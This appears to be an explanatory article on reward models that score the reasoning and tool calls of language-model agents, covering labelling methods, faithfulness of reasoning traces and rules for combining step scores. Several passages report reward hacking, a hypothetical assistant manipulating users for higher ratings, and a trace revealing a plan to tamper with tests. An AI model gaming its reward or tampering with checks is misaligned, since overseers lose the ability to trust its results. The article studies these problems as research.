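# Reward models for reasoning with tools: how they steer a model's reasoning and tool calls, and whether the reasoning shown is the reasoning used

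## Reasoning, tool calls and rewards: the background

A reward model scores the output of another model. Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, use these scores to pick the best of several attempts at a task or to train the model that made the attempts. Early reward models for language models scored finished replies. They learned from people's comparisons of replies to give higher scores to the ones people preferred, and developers then trained the language model to produce replies that scored highly.

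Language models now do much of their work over many rounds. In each round, the model writes some reasoning, queries a search engine or runs a program, and uses the result to continue. A reward model can score each round separately, but its only input is text, and the same network that chooses the actions also writes the reasoning that appears to explain them. This raises the questions of how much the scores improve the reasoning and the tool calls, and whether the written reasoning has much to do with how the model arrived at a call. If it has little, rewarding good reasoning could improve the prose without changing the actions.

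### The loop of reasoning, tool call and observation

Descriptions of the loop usually trace it to the prompting method in *ReAct* (short for "reasoning and acting") by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, three commands for Wikipedia. One searched for a page and returned its first five sentences, one found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and one submitted an answer. The prompt also included a few worked examples that the researchers wrote by hand.

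In one of these examples, the question is which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. The first thought is to search for both and compare them. A Wikipedia search for Arthur's Magazine returns a sentence with the dates 1844–1846. The next thought is that Arthur's Magazine started in 1844 and that First for Women should be searched next. That search returns the year 1989. The last thought is that 1844 is earlier than 1989, and the final command submits Arthur's Magazine as the answer.

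The text that the model writes for itself before acting is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The structured request to run something outside the model is the tool call, and what the tool returns is the observation. One round of the three makes a turn. A whole attempt, the trajectory, then has the form

(prompt, t₁, a₁, o₁, t₂, a₂, o₂, …, answer)

where t stands for the reasoning trace, a for the tool call and o for the observation of each turn. The model writes every t, every a and the answer, while the observations come from outside. Each piece joins the context, meaning the text that the model has available when it writes the next piece, so a₂ comes after the prompt, t₁, a₁, o₁ and t₂.

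Yao and colleagues treat a thought as another kind of action, one that changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It can affect the task only through the context, so it helps only to the extent that later text depends on it. The format does not guarantee that dependence.

The method did better than tool calls alone on both HotpotQA and Fever, but better than reasoning alone only on Fever. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% right, against 25.7% for tool calls without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without tools. On Fever, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, it got 60.9%, against 58.9% for tool calls and 56.3% for reasoning.

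### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

A policy is a rule for choosing the next step given everything so far. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text, and training changes those probabilities.

A reward is a number that scores an attempt or part of one. It can come from a program that checks the answer, from a person, from a reward model, or from a general language model prompted with grading instructions (an LLM judge).

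In reinforcement learning, the policy makes attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Nobody has to write an example solution. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tool-using systems, argues that this is why the method suits agents. Demonstrating a whole research report, with all its searches and dead ends, would take a human annotator too much work and would often be impossible.

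Two algorithms recur in this literature, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Both compare the reward an attempt received with an expected reward, raise the probability of attempts that beat it, lower the probability of the rest, and limit how far a single update can move the policy. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score.

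*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which saves computation by doing without a value model. The saving is large because a value model is usually about the size of the policy. The company DeepSeek then used GRPO to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), value estimates also become inaccurate over long sequences, which makes PPO unstable on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO can do about as well as GRPO when properly tuned, but the tuning takes extra computation.

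In its basic form, GRPO gives each answer a single score, so a correct answer raises the probability of everything in it, including any bad steps. Working out which steps helped or hurt the answer is called the credit assignment problem, and it is the main argument for scoring individual steps.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and the mathematics experiments

An outcome reward scores only the final result of an attempt, and a process reward scores the steps that led to it. A trained model that supplies the score is called an outcome reward model (ORM) if it gives one score to a whole trajectory, or a process reward model (PRM) if it scores every step. An outcome reward often needs no model, since a few lines of code can check a numerical answer against the answer key.

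Researchers first compared process- and outcome-based feedback at length in school mathematics, where the steps are lines of text and tools play almost no part. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind studied a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model's only tool was a calculator. Besides wrong answers, the researchers measured trace error, which is how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators.

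Their most outcome-based method started from a few worked examples, sampled 96 solutions per problem, fine-tuned the model on those with the correct final answer, and repeated the cycle. This is expert iteration, a simpler form of reinforcement learning than PPO or GRPO. The most process-based method fine-tuned the model to imitate solutions written by people. The two models had similar shares of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%, although the first method needed only one to four tokens of human labelling per question (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the second needed hundreds. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's right answers came with a faulty solution, against 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions.

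| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome training | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome training | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Training against an ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
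| Imitation, then training against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The trace error rates are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over two raters. It falls to 7.9% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters say so, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. The pattern across the models is more reliable than any single gap.

The outcome-trained model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. It multiplied three by two, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and arrived at twelve, which is correct. Uesato and colleagues picked this example because it was bad, but it does show that the reward allowed any text as long as the final number was right.

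The table shows a surprisingly large improvement in reasoning from outcome reward models. Uesato and colleagues trained these models only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, yet the models' scores agreed with human verdicts on individual steps 85% of the time, more often than with the outcome labels themselves (77%). This is probably because a network finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. In mathematics a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so step labels and outcome labels nearly coincide. In other tasks a bad step can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

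*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger base model (GPT-4), the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and far more labelling. People labelled about 800,000 individual steps across 75,000 solutions. The researchers did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. For each of 500 test problems, they sampled 1,860 solutions, had each reward model pick one and checked its final answer. The process reward model's pick was correct on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model's pick and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process model also did better on 234 questions from recent exams and contests that the models could not have seen, with 72.9% correct against 63.8% for the outcome model.

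That comparison is confounded because the two reward models were trained on different data. A further experiment with smaller models gave every method the same solutions and varied only the labels, and process labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong gives little information, while labelling the first bad step shows where the mistake is. They think Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage in final answers because that study used too little process labelling, since a small amount only roughly matches a large amount of outcome labelling.

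Their 78.2% measures how often the chosen solutions reached the right answer, not how many were sound throughout. Nobody knew whether the advantage would carry over to other fields either. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), where it also expresses the hope that process supervision would produce models that are both more capable and better aligned with what people endorse.

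### After mathematics: checkable outcomes and two uses for step scores

Developers have mostly relied on outcome rewards instead. According to Sang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce long and useful reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 then showed that outcome rewards were enough to do this, without step-by-step labels. This approach works wherever a program can check the result, such as a numerical answer or code that must pass tests.

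Besides the price of step labels, there was an objection in principle to learned scores. A process reward model is a trained network that makes errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on its scores can learn to exploit those errors, raising the score without improving the reasoning, which is known as reward hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly objects that a process reward model puts an opaque, gameable judge at every step, after answer-checking programs had removed one from the end of the attempt.

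A reward model's flaws matter more when its scores train the policy than when they only select among finished attempts. In best-of-n selection, as in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, the reward model chooses one of n attempts and the policy stays the same. An attempt that fools the reward model may win, but the policy does not learn to produce more like it. When the scores train the policy, training can reinforce any attempt that exploits a flaw.

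Training has the advantage of being done only once, while selection requires n attempts at every question. In the experiments of Uesato and colleagues, however, most of the gain came from selection. The imitation-trained model got 41.1% of the problems wrong with a single answer, and choosing among 96 answers cut this to 14.1%. Reinforcement learning against a reward model reduced the single-answer error to 31.2%, and combining it with selection reduced the error to 12.7%.

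### What tools add

A scorer has more to check in a tool call than in a line of a mathematical solution, which is only text. A tool call can send a message or delete a file, and even a harmless search changes the context for everything that follows. For systems that look up documents, *PRO-Step* (2026) argues that each step needs two checks, one of its logic and one of whether the retrieved passages support it.

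It is also less clear what counts as a correct step. In another of Yao and colleagues' worked examples, a search for "High Plains" returns a page saying that the name refers to two distinct regions, and the next thought corrects the search to "High Plains (United States)". Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that would have to be undone. The first search was of little use, but it would not be a major mistake by that rule. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that, for agents, an action's value has to be estimated from the eventual outcome.

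Tools also move part of the computation out of the model, since the policy chooses the query and the search engine supplies the fact. Yao and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method, with and without Wikipedia access. Invented facts or reasoning lay behind 56% of the wrong answers without Wikipedia and 0% with it, a fall too large to be chance. Among the right answers the figures were 14% and 6%, but that is only seven cases against three, so the difference is only a hint. Tools complicate the scoring, though, because a reward for the right answer rewards the policy for facts the tool supplied as well as for its own reasoning.

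An error in a proof can invalidate the steps after it, but an agent's error also affects the results it gets back from its environment. In the same sample, 23% of the failures with tools came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Reasoning errors made up 47% of the failures with tools and 16% without, partly because the model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and calls. Sang and colleagues describe the same fragility in agents that operate a computer through its screen, where misreading one button can make the whole task fail.

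### Faithfulness and monitorability

The trajectory shows a reasoning trace before each tool call, but the trace may not have caused the call. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. A commentary from appliedAI, a German organisation, similarly notes that writing the reasoning before the action does not guarantee that the model inferred the action from the reasoning.

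Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its action or answer. If a model chooses a search query because of a hint in the prompt but writes that it reached the query by deduction, the written reasoning is unfaithful, even if the deduction is sound.

Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect the model's behaviour. If a trace mentions a plan to tamper with the tests, a reader can catch the tampering even if the trace leaves out most of what led to the plan.

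Faithfulness is thus a relation between the text and the computation, while monitorability is a relation between the text and its reader. A trace can be strong in one and weak in the other. A trace in a private shorthand might track the computation closely and be useless to a reader, while a patchy trace might still reveal the one thing a supervisor needs to know. Both properties differ from correctness, which is what the annotators in the mathematics experiments judged. The face-mask solution is wrong as English, but its arithmetic (three times two, then six times two) may well be how the network reached twelve. A flawless solution could be unfaithful if the network reached the answer by some other route. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the reasoning, for instance by editing it and checking whether the tool call changes. Yao and Cao (2022), in a Google blog post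 also titled *ReAct*, describe an early case in a household text game. The model had been failing, but it completed the task after a person rewrote two of its thoughts.

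## Where the correctness labels for each step come from

A process reward model learns from examples in which each step is already labelled for correctness, so errors in the labels can end up in its scores. In the mathematics experiments, people read the solutions and labelled the steps. Labelling is harder when the model uses tools, because the labeller also has to decide whether a call was worth making and whether its query or code was good.

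*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that is asked to name the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. The model reasons that it should first identify the man's father, searches for him, and gets the correct name, Jean Bretagne Charles de La Trémoille. It then submits that name as its final answer instead of going on to find the grandfather.

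The easiest way to label the search is to give it the outcome of the whole attempt, which is 0. This requires only an answer key, but it penalizes a sensible search for a mistake the model made afterwards, which is an example of the credit assignment problem. Ma and colleagues call the effect on training "gradient conflict". The other labelling methods are all meant to give the search the credit it deserves, but they differ on how much that is.

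### People who mark and rewrite steps

People labeled the steps in *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 485 questions and 1,731 step labels. Each question needs a chain of tool calls in which later calls depend on earlier results. The eleven tools include Google search, a Python interpreter, and weather and stock-market data.

A language model and an annotator with the same tools work through each question together. The model (FireFunction-V1, an open model built for tool use) drafts a plan, which the annotator approves or corrects. The model then writes a step consisting of a thought, an action (the choice of tool) and an action input (the query or code). The annotator marks each part correct if it is a reasonable move towards the final answer, and otherwise marks it incorrect and rewrites it. The model continues from the corrected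 step until it submits an answer that the annotator accepts.

In one example, the question asks what Japan's population will be in ten years, based on its 2023 birth rate, death rate and population and assuming no migration. The annotator accepts the model's first thought and its choice of Google search, but rejects the query, which asked for a growth rate and all three figures at once, and replaces it with a query for the birth rate. That search also returns the death rate (6.6 births and 11.7 deaths per 1,000 people). When the model then searches for the death rate, the annotator rejects the query and replaces it with one for the population.

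In the third step, the model writes a program in which the population grows by 0.12% a year and reaches 125.9 million. In the annotator's version, it shrinks by 0.51% a year to 118.4 million. Finally, the model submits 118,408,275, and the annotator marks this incorrect too, apparently because of the commas, since the annotator's rewrite only removes them.

The binary label "incorrect" therefore covers both a population that grows when it should shrink and a pair of stray commas. Some of the labels are also debatable. The annotator rejected the first query, but it had returned an article reporting a natural decline of more than 800,000 people, which a careful model might have been able to use. The search for the death rate was labeled incorrect only because the number was already in the context, so an annotator who skimmed the earlier results would have labeled it correct.

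Uesato and colleagues had their annotators mark the first major mistake in a solution. Rewriting the mistaken step lets the attempt continue, so it can produce more steps worth labelling. Each rewrite also gives a bad step and a better one from the same starting point. But the later labels all describe steps that follow a rewrite, whereas a reward model in use will mostly score attempts that nobody has corrected.

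In the grandfather case, an annotator following this procedure would presumably mark the search for the father as correct, reject the final answer, and replace it with a second search, for the father of Jean Bretagne Charles.

Human annotators are expensive, though, and they make mistakes. Nath and colleagues inspected every example by hand, reviewed the whole set again with three trusted annotators, and then ran four strong models on the questions. They rechecked each example where all four models disagreed with the reference answer. For the much larger dataset on which they trained reward models, human editing of the questions cost too much, so they used GPT-4o instead. This produced 14,932 corrected steps from 75,000 candidate questions.

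### A strong model as the annotator

Nath and colleagues gave GPT-4o lenient written instructions. They told it to assume that the earlier steps were optimal, give the assistant the benefit of the doubt, and pass any thought that was roughly reasonable and fitted the action. A thought can meet these criteria without being the reasoning that led to the action.

ToolComp also gives some idea of how well a model can replace the annotators. Nath and colleagues showed 16 models the original faulty step next to the human correction and asked them to pick the better one. A tie counted as half a win, so guessing would score 50%. Two versions of GPT-4o scored 71% and 73%, and the best model, o1-preview, scored 80%. Most models did worst on steps around two-thirds of the way through an attempt, where a call typically has to combine the results of several earlier ones. Choosing the better of two steps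 is probably easier than judging one step alone, which is closer to what GPT-4o had to do when it labelled the training data.

Ma and colleagues rely on a model judge from the start. Their Tool-call Reward Model (TRM) learns from the verdicts of DeepSeek-R1, which first attempts the questions with a search tool and then grades its own calls. Each call gets two binary marks. Necessity is 1 if the call makes substantive progress on the task, and quality is 1 if the query or code is sound. The label is their product:

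label = necessity × quality

The search for the father scores 1 × 1 = 1. Repeating it would score 0 × 1 = 0, because the model would already have the information. A vague search for the family name might score 1 × 0 = 0, because the call is necessary but carried out badly.

The judge receives the question and the whole attempt, including every search result and what the model did after each call, but no reference answer. It labels all the calls in one reading, without rerunning any tools. Labelling therefore takes little compute, and the search version of TRM learned from only 10,000 labelled attempts. The judge also reads the thought before each call, so a well-argued thought could make a mediocre query look better than it is. For tasks with many tools, the instructions explicitly allow a call's arguments to count as correct if they match the agent's stated intention.

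Ma and colleagues checked the labels on a random sample of 100 attempts. Human annotators put the accuracy of each mark at 89%. A panel of three models put it at 86% for necessity and 75% for quality, but the panel included DeepSeek-R1, which was partly assessing its own output. Even by the human figures, up to 22% of the labels could rest on at least one wrong mark, if the errors fall on different calls. The share of wrong labels is probably lower, because a wrong mark changes the product only when the other mark is 1.

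### Where the judge's idea of a good step can be wrong

Those accuracy figures measure whether people agree with the judge under its own rubric, but the rubric can be a poor guide to which calls help. Ma and colleagues instruct the judge to give a slightly ambiguous query 0 for quality, even if the search will probably still return something useful. The judge also gave 0 to a program that correctly computed the area of a triangle, because it contained a lot of unused code. That is a fair criticism of the code, but the call still gave the model the correct result.

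Another question asked for the nationality of Bill Dvorak's fifth cousin, and the model searched for Bill Dvorak's nationality. The judge labeled the query low quality and unrelated to what the user needed. That may be right, but a page about Dvorak could easily identify the cousin. The search would then be much like the search for the father, an indirect first step towards finding a relative. The explanation given with the label covers only the wording of the query, not what the search returned.

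Necessity is even harder to label, because it depends on which model is searching. In one attempt, the model had to say whether an airport in Pennsylvania and one in Puerto Rico were in the same country. The judge marked a search on whether the United States and Puerto Rico are one country as unnecessary, along with a reworded repeat of it. The repeat was clearly unnecessary, but the first search returned a passage saying that the United States acquired Puerto Rico after the war of 1898, which is close to the fact needed to answer the question. A large model like DeepSeek-R1 can answer the question from memory, but a small policy might not be able to.

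The same problem arises with arithmetic, where the two sets of instructions contradict each other. The TRM judge marked a program that multiplied 8 × 0.25 × 2 × 0.125 as unnecessary because the calculation is easy to do by hand. Nath and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to assume that the assistant cannot do simple arithmetic without tools, so the same program should pass. A reward model trained on the first set of labels would discourage this call, while one trained on the second would encourage it. Neither rule is obviously right, because running the program is prudent for a small policy that often makes multiplication mistakes but wastes a turn for a strong one.

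### Estimating a step by continuing from it

One way round the disagreement is to measure how often the policy succeeds after taking the step. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, does this with a method called AgentPRM. The method has the policy attempt the same tasks many times, groups the attempts that passed through the same step in the same situation, and averages the rewards they went on to collect. Estimates like this, from repeated random runs, are called Monte Carlo estimates. The label for taking step a in situation s (the history so far) is

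Q̂(s, a) = (1/N) × Σ (rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …)

where N is the number of attempts that took step a in situation s, the sum runs over those attempts, and the r's are the rewards from that turn t to the end. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward usually comes only at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so with γ = 1 the formula gives the share of the N attempts that succeeded. With γ = 0.9, a success ten turns later counts for only about 0.35, and the label then also favours steps that lead to quick success.

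Choudhury rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 and trains the reward model to predict them directly. The training loss for a prediction q is −[Q̂ log q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − q)], which is smallest when q equals Q̂. The reward model can therefore learn that a step is worth 0.75, whereas TRM's labels can only be 0 or 1.

Suppose a policy continues eight times from the point where the search has just returned the father's name. In six runs it then searches for the father of Jean Bretagne Charles and names the right man. In the other two it stops early. The search that returned the father's name therefore gets a label of 6/8 = 0.75. With a weaker policy that stops early in seven of the eight runs, the same search gets 1/8 = 0.125.

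| Source of the label | Search for the father | Submitting the father's name | What the label rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the attempt | 0 | 0 | Being part of an attempt that ends correctly |
| Annotator, as in Nath and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect, rewritten as a second search | A reasonable move given the history |
| Judge, as in Ma and colleagues | 1 | 0, from the answer key | A call that looks necessary and well made |
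| Continuations, stronger policy | 0.75 | 0 | Reaching a point from which this policy often succeeds |
| Continuations, weaker policy | 0.125 | 0 | The same, for a policy that usually stops too soon |

The last two rows have the same search and the same result. A step's label measures the step together with the policy that takes the steps after it, so the label goes out of date as the policy changes. Choudhury therefore repeatedly collects new attempts, retrains the reward model and updates the policy, keeping each new policy close to the one that produced the labels.

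A high value doesn't show that the step helped, either, because even a pointless search gets a high label if the question is easy. If the stronger policy would have reached the grandfather in six runs out of eight without this search, the search contributed nothing but still gets 0.75. The step's contribution is its value minus the policy's success rate before the step. Choudhury discusses this difference, called the advantage, as an alternative target for the reward model.

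The other typical error is noise. Choudhury's experiments use ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Each round of training uses 10,000 attempts on 3,257 games, or about three per game if they are spread evenly. If the policy succeeds half the time from a given step, three attempts from that step will all fail one time in eight, making the step look worthless.

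The groups may be even smaller. Choudhury defines an action as the model's written reasoning plus the command it sends to the game, and two attempts seldom word their reasoning identically. If the matching covers the full text, many groups will contain a single attempt, and the average will be that attempt's discounted outcome. For the grandfather question, the label for the search would then be 0 again.

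The method worked in the game. Over three rounds, a policy with 3 billion parameters went from solving 64.9% of unfamiliar tasks to 88.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, solved 76.1% with the same prompt but no training on the game. Reward hacking also appeared in one run. After about 400 training steps, the success rate started to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Choudhury suggests that one possible cause was basing the labels on too few attempts.

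Ma and colleagues trained the same small policy on search questions with each kind of label. Average accuracy was 34.9% with their judge's labels and 31.9% with labels from continuations, in Choudhury's style. Training on the final answer alone gave 32.8%, so the continuation labels did slightly worse than no step labels. This result fits the worry about noise, but it is weak evidence that judges beat continuations in general, because Ma and colleagues used only one policy and one training algorithm and were testing a rival method against their own.

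Choudhury also tried a variant, InversePRM, that doesn't use outcomes. Its reward model learns to tell an expert's steps from the policy's own, so a step counts as good because an expert took it. Related methods base the label on the probability a model assigns to the recorded action. These labels need no judge or answer key, but a good step can get a low label simply because the expert did something else.

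### Combining tool records with continuations

*Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) labels steps in scientific problems, where the tools include web search and Python libraries for chemistry, biology and physics. Plausible-looking mistakes are common here. For instance, models with search tools often attach the wrong identifier to a real paper's title, and general-purpose judges often miss the error.

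The labelling has two stages. The first uses only the record of what the tool did. A step gets 0 if its search query is malformed or returns nothing, or if its code crashes or runs for more than 300 seconds. In the second stage, a model continues from each remaining step to a final answer K separate times. The label is 1 if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. During these continuations, an LLM judge also assesses the choice of tool, the arguments and how the result is used.

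For the grandfather question, the search passes the first stage because it returned a page. With a threshold of one half, its label would be 1 under the stronger policy and 0 under the weaker one.

The tool record is the easiest evidence to collect, and a crash is hard to dispute. But the record only catches calls that fail outright. A search that returns five irrelevant results passes, and so does a program that runs without errors but computes the wrong quantity. Labels based on the record can also be too harsh. An empty result is sometimes informative, and a program that crashes on a missing import may need only a one-line fix. If the model makes that fix on the next turn, the crash did little harm, but the step is still labeled 0.

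The continuations make labelling slow. The dataset has 86,314 labelled steps from 17,818 attempts. At eight continuations per step, labelling them all would take about 690,000 runs, and Zhao and colleagues note that a single call to a scientific tool often takes one to five minutes. They accept this delay when building the dataset so that the finished reward model can score a step without running any tools.

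The threshold can also mislabel sound steps. On a very hard problem, the model that continues the solution may rarely reach the right answer, so the share of successes stays below the threshold after every step. A sound first search then gets the same 0 as a program that crashed.

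## What the reward model reads, and how its scores rank whole attempts

A process reward model scores each step, but picking the best of several attempts requires one score per attempt, so developers need a rule for combining the step scores. In the main selection experiment with tools, changing this rule raised the accuracy of the chosen attempts from 26% to 60%.

### Two ways of producing a score

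A language model turns its internal state at each token into probabilities for the next token. Nath and colleagues built their PRM by adding another output to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. This output, called a scoring head, is a linear layer that turns the internal state into a single number z. They put a marker token at the end of each step and convert the value of z there into a probability that the step is correct, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

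The internal state at the marker depends only on the text before it, including the question, the earlier turns and the step itself. The PRM therefore has to score a search without information about how the attempt ends, whereas Ma and colleagues' judge had that information.

Training adjusts the head and the rest of the network to minimise the binary cross-entropy, the same loss that Choudhury used, averaged here over the markers:

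L = −(1/K) × Σ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)]

where K is the number of markers in a training example, yₖ is the label (1 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect") and pₖ is the model's probability. For a correct step, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Nath and colleagues' ORM has the same head and the same loss, but only one marker, at the end of the whole attempt.

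A generative PRM instead writes out a check of the steps before it gives a verdict (*A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025). In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues built one for mathematics, called ThinkPRM. They had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of solutions that Lightman and colleagues' annotators had labelled. They kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label and it was not too long. They then fine-tuned smaller reasoning models to write critiques like the 1,000 they had kept, which cover about 8,000 step labels.

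In one example, ThinkPRM checks a solution about a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. According to the solution, the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones, so the surface area stays at 40. ThinkPRM first treats this step as possibly wrong, then works through the geometry again and accepts it.

After the check, Khalifa and colleagues append the question "Is the solution correct?" and compute

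score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the model's probabilities for the next word. This score is a verdict on the whole solution, and the verdicts on individual steps influence it only as text in the context. Whether the written check actually produced the verdict is as uncertain here as it is for a policy's reasoning and its tool calls.

ThinkPRM did better than a conventional PRM that started from the same base model and learned from all of the roughly 712,000 available step labels. Its F1 score for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, which counts both missed errors and false alarms, was up to 8 points higher. It was also better at selecting answers outside mathematics, by 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming, but those tests had only 86 questions and 200 problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems. Without fine-tuning, the reasoning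 models sometimes got stuck in loops until they ran out of tokens, and changing a few words of the instructions could shift their F1 score by 3 to 4 points.

Each written check takes a thousand tokens or more, while a scoring head needs one pass over the text. Khalifa and colleagues also report that the scores cluster near 0 and 1, which presumably makes it hard to rank several attempts that all look good. Once ThinkPRM has marked one step as incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as incorrect. The instructions for the training critiques told the critic to stop at the first incorrect step because the rest did not need analysis. Stopping there is sensible for a proof, but this weakness would matter more with tools, because an agent can run a bad search and then a good one. Khalifa and colleagues did not test ThinkPRM on attempts with tool calls.

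### Choosing one attempt out of thirty

Nath and colleagues tested their scoring-head models on tool use with ToolComp problems. They used two generator models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of it fine-tuned on 11,654 attempts that GPT-4o had corrected. Each generator made 50 attempts at each problem, and the researchers discarded any that never reached a final answer. They drew 30 of the 50 at random, took the one with the highest score and checked its final answer, then repeated this 500 times and averaged the results.

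On the plain model's attempts, the PRM's pick was right 42.65% of the time and the ORM's pick 23.89%. On the fine-tuned model's attempts, the PRM reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the ORM. That accuracy was close to the share of problems on which at least one of the 30 attempts was right, so a better reward model could have added little. It was also close to the 61.83% scored by o1-preview, the strongest model that Nath and colleagues ran on the benchmark, though the small model needed 30 attempts per problem. As training data increased, the PRM's lead over the ORM grew most on the 62 problems that took nine to twelve steps.

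The ORM may have been a weak baseline because of its training data. Its positive examples were GPT-4o's corrected versions of the policy's attempts, and its negative examples were the original attempts in which GPT-4o had changed at least one step, so an original attempt that reached the right answer after one clumsy search could be labeled negative. An ORM trained on labels from the answer key, as in the mathematics experiments, might have narrowed the gap.

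Nath and colleagues also tested several versions of the PRM on ToolComp itself and compared the best one with the ORM, whose score had only one version. The PRM versions differed in, among other things, what counted as a step and whether the text before the marker included the tool's output. The accuracies below are for the fine-tuned model's attempts.

| What receives a score | Observation included | Observation left out |
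|---|---|---|
| The whole turn | 60.25% | 55.43% |
| The thought, the choice of tool and its input separately | 49.48% | 45.70% |

With 485 problems, chance can move each figure by about four points in either direction. The differences between the four versions are more reliable because all four ranked the same attempts, but the gap between whole turns and parts of turns is still the safer finding.

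The observation plausibly helps because a search query that looks fine can return a page about the wrong person, and a program that looks fine can crash. Without the observation, the PRM has to score the call without its result, at least until the next turn. *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, a 2026 paper on data-analysis agents, likewise treats the thought, action and observation as one step.

The reason the separate scores did poorly is less certain. Nath and colleagues suggest that the finer labels are noisier and leave the model less freedom to learn what makes one step better than another. The way they combined the scores may also have contributed. They reported the 60.25% for a rule that takes the highest score in the attempt, and if they used this rule for all four versions, the separate scores were at a disadvantage. Google search is the right tool in nearly every attempt, so nearly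 every attempt would contain a high score for choosing it, and the maximum would do little to tell good attempts from bad ones.

### From step scores to one score

Nath and colleagues tried four rules for turning the step scores into one number. The maximum gave 60.25%, the average 25.74%, the minimum 23.68% and the product 23.06%. The ORM got about 49% on the same attempts, so the PRM beat it only with the maximum.

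The question about the grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille shows how the rules can differ. Suppose a PRM has scored three attempts at it, with invented scores:

- **Attempt A** searches for the father (0.8), wastes a turn on a vague search for the family name (0.1), searches for the father's father (0.8) and submits the right name (0.9).
- **Attempt B** searches for the father (0.8) and submits the father's name (0.6).
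- **Attempt C** runs a very precise search for the father (0.95) and then submits an invented name (0.2).

| Rule | A: errs and recovers | B: stops early | C: invents a name | Attempt chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | C |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.58 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.19 | B |
| Last step only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |

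The average, minimum and product all reject the only correct attempt because of its one wasted search. Nath and colleagues read through attempts and their scores and also found that the minimum and the average heavily penalised any wrong step, even if the model recovered from it and answered correctly. The product also favoured short attempts, since each further step multiplies the total by a number below 1. Three steps at 0.9 give 0.73, while ten give 0.35.

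The geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product of an attempt's T step scores, removes the preference for short attempts. *Grounding the Score* (2026) found it the best or nearly the best of five rules for problems that combine images and text. It would still choose B here, scoring B 0.69 and A 0.49, because a single very low step score pulls down A's mean.

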